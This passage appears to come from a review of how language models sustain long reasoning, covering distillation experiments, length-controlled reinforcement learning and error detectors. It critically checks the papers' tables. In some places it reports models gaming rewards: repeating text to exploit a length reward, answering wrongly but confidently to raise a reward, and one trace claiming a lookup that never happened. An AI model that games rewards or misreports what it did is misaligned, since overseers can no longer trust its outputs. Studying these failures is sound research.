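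Later results showed that the collapse was not a fixed limit on long tasks. The million-step solution to the Towers of Hanoi described earlier went far beyond the point of collapse, though not in a single trace. GPT-5 did keep its long running totals within one response.

### One long chain or several short ones?

A user with a fixed token budget can run several chains in parallel and choose among their answers, or run them in sequence, with each attempt building on the last. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared the two at equal budgets using five open-weight models and three benchmarks. Sequential reasoning was more accurate in 95.6% of configurations, with gains of up to 46.7%. They improved accuracy further by giving more weight to chains with lower entropy.

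*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reached a similar result in competitive programming. A single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and solved 34% of the problems. At 160,000 tokens, repeated checking and refinement solved about 49%, compared with 45% for parallel attempts. Combining both approaches worked best. Parallel attempts finish sooner than repeated refinement.

In sequential reasoning, each new attempt can inherit errors from earlier ones, as Cheng and colleagues found when they showed models incorrect solutions. Independent chains avoid this but require a way to choose among them.

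In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) included the cost of that choice. They tested five inexpensive reasoning models and compared them with a single attempt by the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives results for one of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 competition mathematics problems at the full price.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
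|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, criticise and revise | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, vote among three answers | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, pick the best of three answers itself | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

The parallel methods solved more problems than revision but also cost more, so the table does not show that they would solve more on the same budget. Opus solved more problems than any of these methods and cost less than either parallel method.

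In programming, how the final program was chosen mattered more than the number of attempts. When the five models picked among three of their own programs, they submitted 376 correct programs out of a possible 500. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests supplied with each problem gave 453. Many of the losses occurred because the model had not returned a usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total from 376 to 437.

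Revision did worst on tasks that involved operating apps, where a mistaken action can have lasting effects. Flash completed 78 of 160 such tasks when it worked normally, but only 55 when it reviewed its progress after every two steps.

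## What must a model learn in training to reason stably at length?

A model can learn long reasoning from traces with many wrong numbers, as long as most steps follow from the ones before. It learns much less from traces whose steps are out of order, and traces full of false reasoning can do serious harm. Copying how often a strong model reflects or branches seems to give only part of the benefit of copying its traces. The traces also have to suit the model learning from them, and reinforcement learning may need extra controls to keep the model's own traces from growing until they reach the length limit.

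### What happens when researchers damage the traces?

In distillation, a student model imitates a stronger teacher's mistakes along with its methods. Li, Cao and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They took 4,618 traces in which an early version of QwQ-32B had solved a mathematics problem, damaged them in different ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The student averaged 54.2% on four mathematics benchmarks before training. The table gives its average after training on each version, with the share of digits, words or steps affected in brackets.

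| Change to the traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers instead | 63.1 |
| Digits randomised | 64.5 (20%), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%), 2.7 (all) |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 62.3 (20%), 65.9 (50%), 63.0 (all) |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%), 57.2 (67%), 56.1 (all) |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%), 53.5 (67%), 49.5 (all) |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 (33%), 52.0 (67%), 44.5 (all) |

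Randomising every digit left the student able to solve almost nothing, so the paper's conclusion that structure is critical and the content of individual steps has minimal impact is too strong. Changing a third of the steps also did about as much harm as wrong answers did. Differences of two or three points are probably noise, since removing 20% of the keywords appeared to do more damage than removing them all.

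The sudden collapse between 70% and 100% random digits probably happens because the student can still learn the right pattern while the original digits are more common than the alternatives. When 70% of digits are random, the original digit appears in a given position 37% of the time, and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the student has nothing consistent to learn.

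Heavily disrupting the order of steps reduced accuracy, even though the students picked up the style of long reasoning. After training on shuffled traces, a student began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on traces with replaced steps wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Training on these traces made the student perform worse than no training at all, even though every replacement step was coherent and came from a correct trace.

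This is a problem for any account of learning based on transition matrices, because the replacement destroyed the logical connection between steps, and a matrix does not record that connection. A more precise test would replace each step with one of the same kind from another problem, which would leave the matrix unchanged.

As part of their molecular account, Chen and colleagues replaced words such as "wait", "maybe" and "however" in QwQ's traces with equivalents such as "hold on", "perhaps" and "on the other hand". Students learned faster from the original words, but those trained on the alternatives reached similar accuracy with enough training. According to the main text, one version removed the words altogether, whereas the appendix describes replacements in both. Traces with "hold on" still contain examples of reflection, so replacement shows only that the exact word is dispensable.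 The removal experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence that reflection can persist without the words that usually mark it.

### False reasoning and human solutions

Random digits are an unusual kind of error. A hallucinated premise is more like a plausible but false argument, and *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that training on such arguments harms student models more. Gemma-2-27B wrote solutions to competition problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on them. These were ordinary step-by-step solutions, not the long traces that reasoning models produce. The table gives the student's best accuracy on MATH-500 during training.

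| Training solutions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 17 |
| Written by people, paraphrased by Gemma-2-27B | 20 |
| Written by Gemma-2-27B, right answers | 23 |
| Written by Gemma-2-27B, wrong answers | 19 |
| Right answers, mixed with 25% entirely flawed solutions | 18 |
| Right answers, mixed with 50% entirely flawed solutions | 14 |
| Right answers, mixed with 75% entirely flawed solutions | 12 |
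| Entirely flawed solutions only | 8 |

A wrong answer is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, which helps explain why the student learned more from solutions with wrong answers than from correct human ones. The researchers read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a number puzzle like the 24 Game in which the target varies. The same student scored 36% after training on solutions that reached the target and 16% after training on solutions that missed it.

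The entirely flawed solutions contained invented formulas and false lemmas. Mixing in 25% flawed solutions removed most of the advantage over training on human solutions, and training only on flawed ones gave less than half the score of training on human solutions. Unlike random digits, these errors could be consistent enough for the student to learn.

Chandra and colleagues attribute the weakness of human solutions to unfamiliar wording. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B predicted human solutions much less well (a loss of 0.86) than model-written ones (0.57), and paraphrasing helped. With the larger Gemma-2-9B as the student, paraphrased human solutions gave the best result, 37% compared with 30% for the originals. But familiar wording isn't enough, since the entirely flawed solutions were about as predictable as the good ones (a loss of 0.59) and gave the worst results.

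Chen and colleagues also report that human traces fail to teach long reasoning, but they compared only 50 human solutions with 50 traces from R1. In a larger comparison by Li and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short worked solutions from a public dataset lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training it instead on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ raised its accuracy to 89.2%. The short solutions left out the dead ends and corrections that the long traces contained, and this difference may matter as much as whether a person or a model wrote them.

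Chen and colleagues propose instead that only structures in which entropy converges quickly support stable learning. They calculated how much an entropy-based measure of information changed at each step. It changed by less than 0.1 in 81.3% of the human cases, and by more than 0.1 in 76.1% of R1's. To show that this difference between the texts affects learning, they would have to train student models on traces that differ only in this respect.

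### The best teacher depends on the student

The main distillation experiment in the molecular paper used 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts-3. Three teacher models answered the questions, and eight student models trained on their answers for one pass through the data. The table gives each student's average percentage score across six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to the AIME. "Base" models have had only pretraining, and "Instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

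| Student | Before training | R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces | QwQ-32B traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 2.70 | 19.52 | 33.69 | 20.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 25.32 | 33.99 | 39.27 | 35.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 20.78 | 19.86 | 40.25 | 24.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 39.59 | 45.38 | 48.94 | 46.31 |
| Qwen2.5-32B Base | 25.00 | 19.90 | 50.62 | 54.51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 52.76 | 57.52 | 73.05 | 74.16 |
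| Llama-3.1-70B Base | 21.58 | 18.42 | 49.18 | 53.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B Instruct | 37.45 | 55.39 | 66.21 | 66.93 |

R1's traces lowered the average score of three of the four base models, although Chen and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The R1 results for Qwen2.5-7B Base and Qwen2.5-32B Base are identical on five of the six benchmarks. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to score the same by chance, so at least one row probably contains a copying error.

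Training on R1's traces raised Qwen2.5-7B Base's score from 40% to 76% on GSM8K but lowered it from 27% to 10% on the AMC, a high-school math competition. The model could have learned to reason at length and then reached its output limit on harder problems, but the paper does not report how many responses were cut off.

The molecular paper cites the gap between R1 and gpt-oss as evidence that small structural differences have large effects. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, ranked the two in the opposite order. They trained five base models on traces from each of 11 teachers, using 5,000 problems, and averaged the results over three runs. The table compares the two studies on the four benchmarks they share.

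| Base student | Teacher | Chen and colleagues (%) | Yang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QwQ-32B | 13.1 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b | 25.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QwQ-32B | 15.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | 40.7 |

The studies used different problems and training settings, and either difference could change the ranking. But Qwen2.5-7B can evidently learn well from R1's traces, even with a quarter as many problems. R1's poor result in the molecular paper is therefore weak evidence about the structure of its reasoning.

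Stronger teachers did not reliably produce better students in the second study either. Traces from Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave Llama-3.1-8B its best result. Yang and colleagues propose a measure of how well a trace suits a student:

rank–surprisal ratio = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ),

where rₖ is the position of token k in the student's list of likely next tokens, and sₖ = −log pₖ is its surprisal, which is high when the student gives the token a low probability. A token with a probability of 10% that ranks second has a ratio of 2 / 2.3, or about 0.9. One with a probability of 0.1% that ranks fortieth has a ratio of 40 / 6.9, or about 5.8. A low ratio marks text that the student would not usually write but still finds plausible.

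Students trained on traces with lower ratios tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces from Qwen3-8B had a ratio of 2.89 and led to a score of 52.0%, while traces from gpt-oss-20b had a ratio of 3.83 and led to 42.7%. Predictability alone tracked scores less closely. Magistral Small's traces were easier for this student to predict than Qwen3-8B's but led to only 47.6%, perhaps because they contained less that was new to it. The correlation doesn't prove that the ratio itself matters, since the teachers' traces also differ in length and accuracy.

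*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) attributes some of the harm from unfamiliar traces to "confident conflicts", where the student assigns high probability to one token and training pushes it towards another. Its method blends the teacher's and student's probabilities at each token, using the student's entropy to set the teacher's share. In its experiments, this improved mathematical reasoning and preserved more of the student's general abilities than imitating the teacher throughout. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests compatibility more directly, by giving a student the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish it.

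### Training on summaries

Chen and colleagues argue that showing users a summary of a model's reasoning, as several commercial developers do, protects the reasoning from imitation. They trained student models on the visible thinking of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and separately on summaries of reasoning traces from gpt-oss and QwQ.

For Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the Gemini row is identical in every column to the row for summarised gpt-oss traces, with an average of 16.43. The Claude row is likewise identical to the row for summarised QwQ traces, with an average of 23.06. The matching rows cannot count as separate evidence. Chen and colleagues posted a revised version in January 2026, four days after the first, and no later version explains the match.

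The results for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct do not have this problem. Full traces from gpt-oss and QwQ raised its average from 39.59 to 48.94 and 46.31, respectively, but summaries of those traces lowered it to 37.17 and 36.77. The summaries do seem to leave out what the student needed, which might be the pattern of reflection and branching, as the paper argues, or simply the intermediate steps.

### Can a student learn from the pattern alone?

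If the pattern of steps makes a trace useful for training, an ordinary model that follows the right pattern should be able to write useful traces. Chen and colleagues first tested this by showing Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct one example trace and asking it to solve new problems the same way. When the example was random, the model wrote only six to eight steps, and student models trained on these traces improved little. The students improved substantially when the examples were chosen so that their distribution of step types had a correlation of about 0.9 with a target distribution.

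How to interpret this result depends on the target, which the paper leaves unclear. The main text implies that the target comes from strong reasoning, but according to the appendix, the researchers compared each example with Qwen2.5-32B's own trace for the same question. If so, the best examples resembled what Qwen would have written anyway, and the experiment would support familiarity as an explanation at least as much as an ideal structure.

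Their main method, Mole-Syn, takes the pattern from a strong teacher and the text from an ordinary model. It works as follows:

1. Label the steps in 20,000 traces from QwQ or gpt-oss and calculate the transition matrix.
2. Begin with branching, and prompt the ordinary model to explore a path for the question.
3. Draw the next kind of step at random, using the probabilities in the current row of the matrix.
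4. Give the model the question and the text so far, and prompt it for a step of that kind, or for the answer if it can already give one.
5. Repeat until it answers, then train the student on the finished traces.

In the small matrix from the primes example, branching led to reflection every time, so the second step would always be reflection. The third would be equally likely to be routine work or more branching.

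The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct in per cent.

| Training traces | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.89 | 35.20 | 4.17 | 1.04 | 25.32 |
| Ordinary Qwen distillation | 76.50 | 39.80 | 4.38 | 1.04 | 27.84 |
| Mole-Syn, QwQ matrix | 84.31 | 50.20 | 5.21 | 1.67 | 32.29 |
| Mole-Syn, gpt-oss matrix | 83.24 | 51.80 | 4.79 | 1.04 | 32.40 |
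| Direct QwQ distillation | 82.41 | 60.80 | 4.38 | 8.33 | 35.73 |
| Direct gpt-oss distillation | 79.00 | 60.80 | 10.83 | 7.71 | 39.27 |

Mole-Syn gained about 4.5 points over ordinary Qwen distillation, closing 40% of the gap to direct gpt-oss distillation. Most of the improvement came on easier problems. On AIME 2025, the student trained with the gpt-oss matrix got five right answers in 480 attempts, the same as before training. The choice of matrix also made almost no difference, although training on the two teachers' own traces gave averages 3.5 points apart. The matrix therefore did not transfer what made gpt-oss the better teacher for this student.

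The gain over ordinary distillation is uncertain. Five of the six benchmark scores behind the 27.84 average match those for another student, Qwen2.5-7B Base. For Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, Mole-Syn raised the average by about five points but lowered both AIME scores. Nearly all of that gain came from the AMC, where the untrained model's reported score was 22.66%, well below its 38.07% on a harder olympiad set.

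Mole-Syn also depends heavily on the model that writes the traces. When Llama-3.1-8B Instruct wrote its own training traces with this method, its average score fell from 25.32 to 13.95. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote them, the smaller model's average rose to 31.97. The paper reports an even better result with Qwen-32B as the writer, but every score in that row is identical to the corresponding score for direct QwQ distillation.

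To isolate the effect of the matrix, the researchers would need a control that used the same prompts in an arbitrary order, because repeated requests to reflect and try alternatives may produce longer and more careful solutions regardless of the order.

### Does mixing teachers confuse a student?

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a student on 10,000 traces from R1 and 10,000 from gpt-oss, either shuffled together or one set after the other. The student did worse than when trained on 20,000 traces from either teacher alone. Its pattern of steps also varied, and matrices from different samples of its output correlated at no more than 0.8. Chen and colleagues call this "structural chaos" and compare it to forcing two stable molecules together.

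A mixture of two sources would normally give a result between the two, so a score below both suggests interference. But the two teachers' transition matrices are very similar, so they do not explain what was incompatible. The teachers also differ in vocabulary, length and level of detail. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) likewise warns that mismatched teachers can disrupt the transfer of long chains, and proposes considering each teacher's compatibility with the student.

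Training on traces that mix several teachers can also work. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models write each trace together. At every step, each model proposes a continuation of the shared text. A separate model then calculates how probable the known right answer has become, and the method keeps the four most promising partial traces. They used 817 problems and report students that approach or even surpass their teachers.

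In these traces, each teacher continues from the others' text, so the argument stays coherent when the teacher changes. Yun and colleagues also used students that had already learned from R1, and they chose steps with access to the correct answer. Their result shows that several teachers can contribute to one student without making its reasoning unstable, but it does not show that mixing whole traces is safe.

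### What has to be there before reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces some of the time. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen had already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama.

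To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included checking, backtracking and other strategies. Llama then matched Qwen's progress. It did equally well when the example solutions were all wrong but contained the same behaviours. It stayed at about 30–35% when fine-tuned on empty traces or on traces of the same length filled with placeholder text.

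Wrong examples may have done no harm because the task was Countdown. A program can check every Countdown answer, so reinforcement learning could correct any bad habits afterwards. The examples also didn't need to teach facts. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result without Countdown examples by further pretraining Llama on mathematical web pages selected for these behaviours and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. A control set with few such behaviours helped much less. They tested only small models, and only on Countdown.

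*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared starting points for reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B kept improving as more long traces from QwQ were added to its training data, passing 70% on MATH-500, but levelled off below 55% when trained on short solutions. Reinforcement learning then added more than three points to the models trained on long traces and almost nothing to the others.

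They also tested traces assembled from parts, an approach close to Mole-Syn. An ordinary model wrote steps such as breaking down the problem, and o1-mini wrote the reflections. Students trained on these traces scored 48.2% on MATH-500 and 18.1% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 54.1% and 32.0% for students trained on QwQ's own traces. Reinforcement learning improved the students trained on assembled traces by 4.2 points on MATH-500 but by little or nothing on other tests.

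Chen and colleagues report a better outcome for Mole-Syn. Reinforcement learning raised the Llama student from 32.29 to 38.44, close to the 39.72 of a student that started from QwQ's traces. But the benchmarks were all mathematical, so they would not reveal the weakness in general knowledge that the earlier study found.

### Keeping length under control

Rewarding a model for correct answers can lengthen its reasoning until training breaks down. When Yang, Tong and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the reasoning traces of two models grew to the 16,000-token limit. More and more responses ended without an answer, and training accuracy eventually fell almost to zero.

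Their remedy was a reward that also depends on length. If L is the length of the trace and L_max the limit, the reward follows a cosine curve between two chosen values:

R(L) = r_end + ½(r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL / L_max)).

The reward depends on both the answer's correctness and the trace's length. The reward for a right answer falls with length, which encourages brevity. The penalty for a wrong answer also shrinks with length, which encourages longer reasoning when the model is likely to be wrong. A trace that reaches the length limit gets a fixed penalty. As in DeepSeek's training, the reward does not depend on whether the intermediate steps are true.

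The new reward made length and training accuracy much steadier, but had a smaller effect on final scores. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 46.9% across four benchmarks after 80 training steps with the new reward, compared with 45.1% with the old one.

The balance between rewards and penalties also affects when a model stops. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering gains points on average once the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, that threshold rises to 80%. In the experiments, lower rewards for right answers relative to wrong ones led to longer traces. Traces grew explosively when the reward for a right answer increased with length.

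With enough training, models learned to exploit the length reward. On hard questions they repeated themselves instead of trying to find a solution, and they used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that they were branching less. A penalty on repeated sequences of words reduced this behavior, shortened the traces and improved scores.

Training also depends on how much credit early tokens receive for the final reward. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a token's credit by a discount factor γ once for every token between it and the reward. A useful idea 5,000 tokens before the answer receives full credit when γ is 1, but less than 1% of it when γ is 0.999. In experiments, lowering the discount factor for correct answers made the model branch more, quickly abandon approaches that did not work immediately, and become less accurate. A low factor worked better for the repetition penalty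 because it directed the penalty at the repeated words.

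## What keeps a chain on course while it is being written?

Running a program or a proof checker is the most dependable way to catch a false step, because the result comes from outside the model. Other methods monitor the model's uncertainty, train a detector on its hidden states, or have a second model read the steps. These methods work on more kinds of problems, but they can miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the trace, or interrupt reasoning that was going well. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, likewise ranks a step checked by execution above one scored by a learned model.

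### Resetting a chain when uncertainty builds up

Neither a model's uncertainty, which is available at every token, nor a prompt to reconsider adds new information about the problem. Some methods still use uncertainty to time their interventions. RED intervenes when entropy is high and unstable, and *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to determine when a model should discard its reasoning so far and restart from a summary.

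Their controller, Halo, monitors attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it computes the next one. The entropy of these weights is low when the model concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. Halo averages this entropy across the model to get H, and calculates

drift = 0.85H − 2.5.

It adds the drift to a running score and triggers a reset when the score reaches 5. If H stayed at 3.5, the score would rise by 0.475 per step and trigger a reset after 11 steps. The score falls when H is below about 2.94.

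At a reset, the same model summarises the last conclusion it considers verified. The program then deletes the rest of the reasoning, and the model continues from the question and the summary. This is similar to the shortened context that helped models keep a running total, but the summary can preserve older results.

The paper's worked example shows the risk of letting a model verify itself. The model must find the smallest positive integer x for which log₂(x² − 4x) is greater than 5. After the reset, the "verified progress" lists the roots of x² − 4x = 32 as about −4.47 and 8.47, but the correct roots are −4 and 8. The final answer, 9, is right only because it is the next integer after both 8 and 8.47. The example also contradicts the formula. With the stated usual entropy of 0.8, the score would be far below zero by step 15, but the example puts it at 5.2. Since the formula has no lower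 limit, a long confident stretch could delay a reset until well after the reasoning had gone wrong.

The table gives results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Method | Solved (%) | Tokens, relative to one plain chain |
|---|---|---|
| One plain chain | 12.5 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote among ten chains | 15.8 | 2.15 |
| Tree search | 21.3 | 3.50 |
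| CoT-Valve, which favours short chains | 40.2 | 0.85 |
| Halo | 42.7 | 1.29 |

The methods used different amounts of compute. Halo used fewer tokens than voting or tree search, so extra compute cannot explain its lead over them. But CoT-Valve came within 2.5 points of Halo with a third fewer tokens, so keeping chains short may give most of the benefit. The token count for voting is also odd, because ten chains should use about ten times as many tokens as one.

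Other tables in the paper conflict with this one. A comparison across models gives Llama 3.1 70B 76.8% on Omni-MATH with a plain chain, compared with 12.5% here, and the difference in model version is unlikely to explain the gap. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Halo scores 56.8% in one table and 49.7% in another, with the same settings. Li and colleagues also report no control with resets at fixed intervals, which would show whether attention entropy picks better moments to reset. Halo's 42.7% is therefore weak evidence that monitoring uncertainty keeps a chain on course.

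Rewarding a model for being certain can make it less accurate. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a training run in which the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed after 150 steps, because the model had learned to give wrong answers confidently.

### Detecting drift from hidden states

A trained detector also draws on labelled examples of earlier mistakes. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection*, Lu and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise steps that introduce an error and another to recognise traces that still depend on an earlier error. In this invented trace, a model calculates the weekly opening hours of a shop that is open from 9:00 to 17:30, six days a week.

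| Step | Text | Step label | Prefix label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop opens six days a week. | Sound | Sound |
| 2 | From 9:00 to 17:30 is 7.5 hours. | False | False |
| 3 | 6 × 7.5 = 45 hours a week. | Sound | False |
| 4 | Wait, 9:00 to 17:00 is already 8 hours, so each day is 8.5 hours. | Sound | Sound |
| 5 | 6 × 8.5 = 51 hours a week. | Sound | Sound |

Step 3 is valid on its own but uses the false value 7.5, so a detector that judged each step separately would stop flagging an error there, even though the trace was still wrong. The prefix label stays false until the model corrects the premise in step 4.

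The detector works as follows:

1. Treat each sentence as a step, and take the hidden states of its tokens from a middle layer of the model.
2. Average them, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first, because later tokens reflect more of the sentence.
3. Feed the average to the first classifier, which estimates the probability s that this step introduces an error.
4. Feed the average and s to the second classifier, which estimates the probability q that the trace so far has gone wrong.

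The second score is cumulative only because the hidden states depend on all the earlier text, and the program does not add up past alarms.

The second classifier learns from the prefix labels, with extra weight on the last step. Training also adds a penalty of (s − q)² × s² whenever s is greater than q. With s at 0.9 and q at 0.3, the penalty is about 0.29. With s at 0.3 and q at 0.1, it is less than 0.004. A high s therefore pulls q up, while a low s has almost no effect. There is no penalty when q is greater than s, so q can stay high through sound steps such as step 3.

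The next table compares this method with a simpler one that averages all the hidden states so far. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong case higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is chance. The simpler method's results come before the arrow, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | AUC, single steps | AUC, final answer | Accuracy, final answer | Answers that were wrong |
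|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 → 87.8 | 61.1 → 72.7 | 77.7 → 78.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0 → 86.7 | 78.7 → 81.1 | 71.3 → 76.1 | 66.6 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B | 90.4 → 93.3 | 91.3 → 92.2 | 87.4 → 87.5 | 48.3 |

The 78% accuracy on Llama is only about five points higher than the score from calling every answer wrong. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because right and wrong answers were almost equally common. But the simpler method did nearly as well on DeepSeek, so the new design adds little for the only reasoning model in the test.

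The detector also misses most early errors, which leave the most room for drift. On Llama, it caught about a third of the false steps in the first third of a trace and more than 80% in the last third. About a quarter of its alarms were false at every stage of the trace.

The prefix score can also stay high after a model recovers from an error. Asked when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived, one model identified Descartes but then invented details about his birthplace, and the score rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The model returned to the question and gave the right dates, but eight steps later the score was still 0.71. A program that stopped traces when the score reached 0.5 would have cut this one off before the correct answer.

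Another case, a puzzle about five golfers, raises doubts about the labels. According to one clue, Mya finished second-to-last. After much contradictory reasoning, the model chose the option that repeats this clue. The paper marks this answer wrong and gives Dan as the right one, which is impossible for the question as printed. The last prefix label had to agree with the answer key, so a mistake in the key would have made that label false.

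Lu and colleagues detect errors but do not test a way to correct them. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses detectors both to find hallucinated names and other entities during generation and to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them.

### Having another model check the steps

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step of a trace. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common way to produce its training scores. A program cuts a trace after a given step and has a model finish it many times. If 12 of 16 continuations reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. This score measures the chance of success from that point, so a false step can score well if the model usually corrects it.

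Training can also work without scores for individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checking model only for judging final answers correctly, and the model also gets better at checking individual steps.

*PRISM* (2026) uses the same model as writer and checker, with different prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b writes ten solutions to each problem and then revises them in five rounds. In each round, the checker scores the solutions step by step, and the program can replace weak solutions with copies of strong ones. A revision that raises the score always replaces the original, while one that halves the score does so 42% of the time. The table gives percentage accuracy on two mathematics competitions and 120 science questions, with the total cost at fixed token prices.

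| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 | $0.08 |
| Majority vote among ten | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 | $0.87 |
| Vote weighted by step scores | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | $1.01 |
| Repeatedly merging solutions, without step scores | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | $4.03 |
| Revision guided by step scores | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | $6.76 |

Weighting votes by step scores made almost no difference. The scores seem more useful for deciding which revisions to keep. On the science questions, revision guided by the scores corrected more answers than it made wrong, by a wider margin than the other methods. But merging solutions without step scores gave similar accuracy with 60% of the compute. Scores from a more capable model should help more, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did improve further when a 14- or 30-billion-parameter model scored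 its work.

*OPV* (2025) trains a separate checker on expert labels. Because long traces are hard to check, the checker reads a summary of the finished reasoning instead. It raised a distilled R1 model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.2% to 73.3% as compute increased. The checker needs a finished trace, so it can reject a bad solution but cannot stop one midway.

### Running code and looking things up

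A tool can return a fact that contradicts the model. In the primes example, a short program would have rejected 91.

Code might help because it states a method more clearly than prose, or because a computer runs it without mistakes. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these explanations. Six models attempted 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting and graph algorithms. They solved 17.2% by reasoning in prose and 17.4% by writing a program and working out its output themselves. When Python ran the same programs, 48.8% of the answers were right. Running the program corrected a wrong answer in 33.1% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 1.6%.

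Execution therefore accounts for almost all of the gain. More than half of the answers were still wrong, because running a program does not correct a mistake in its method. The models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models make fewer errors when they trace a program themselves, so execution may help them less.

*E-Bench* (2026), a test of 11 models on multi-step tasks in commercial products, found that code helped most with filtering records and computing totals. It helped less when a model had to judge an exact boundary or work out which earlier result a step depended on. In mathematics, *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) found that its model used code more often to look for ideas, by exploring small cases or searching through possibilities, than to do precise arithmetic.

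Retrieval can supply a fact that the model never stored, but a trace may describe a search that never happened. In the Descartes example, the model wrote that it would "look up" the author and cited a Larousse dictionary, although it had no search tool. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks intermediate results against a record of the evidence and scores them separately from the final answer. A right answer based on an invented source would then lose credit. Retrieved text can also distract a model, as irrelevant text did when Serval's model lost count of its records.

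### Proof checkers and badly stated theorems

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. A small, trusted program checks that each inference follows from the ones before, so it can catch an invalid step in a proof of any length, but it cannot check whether the code states the theorem its author intended.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful version states that a nonempty compact set contains a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. Without the nonempty condition, the theorem is false, and Lean will reject any attempted proof. A worse mistake is to reverse the order and state that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself, so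 Lean would accept a proof of it even though it establishes nothing about maximums.

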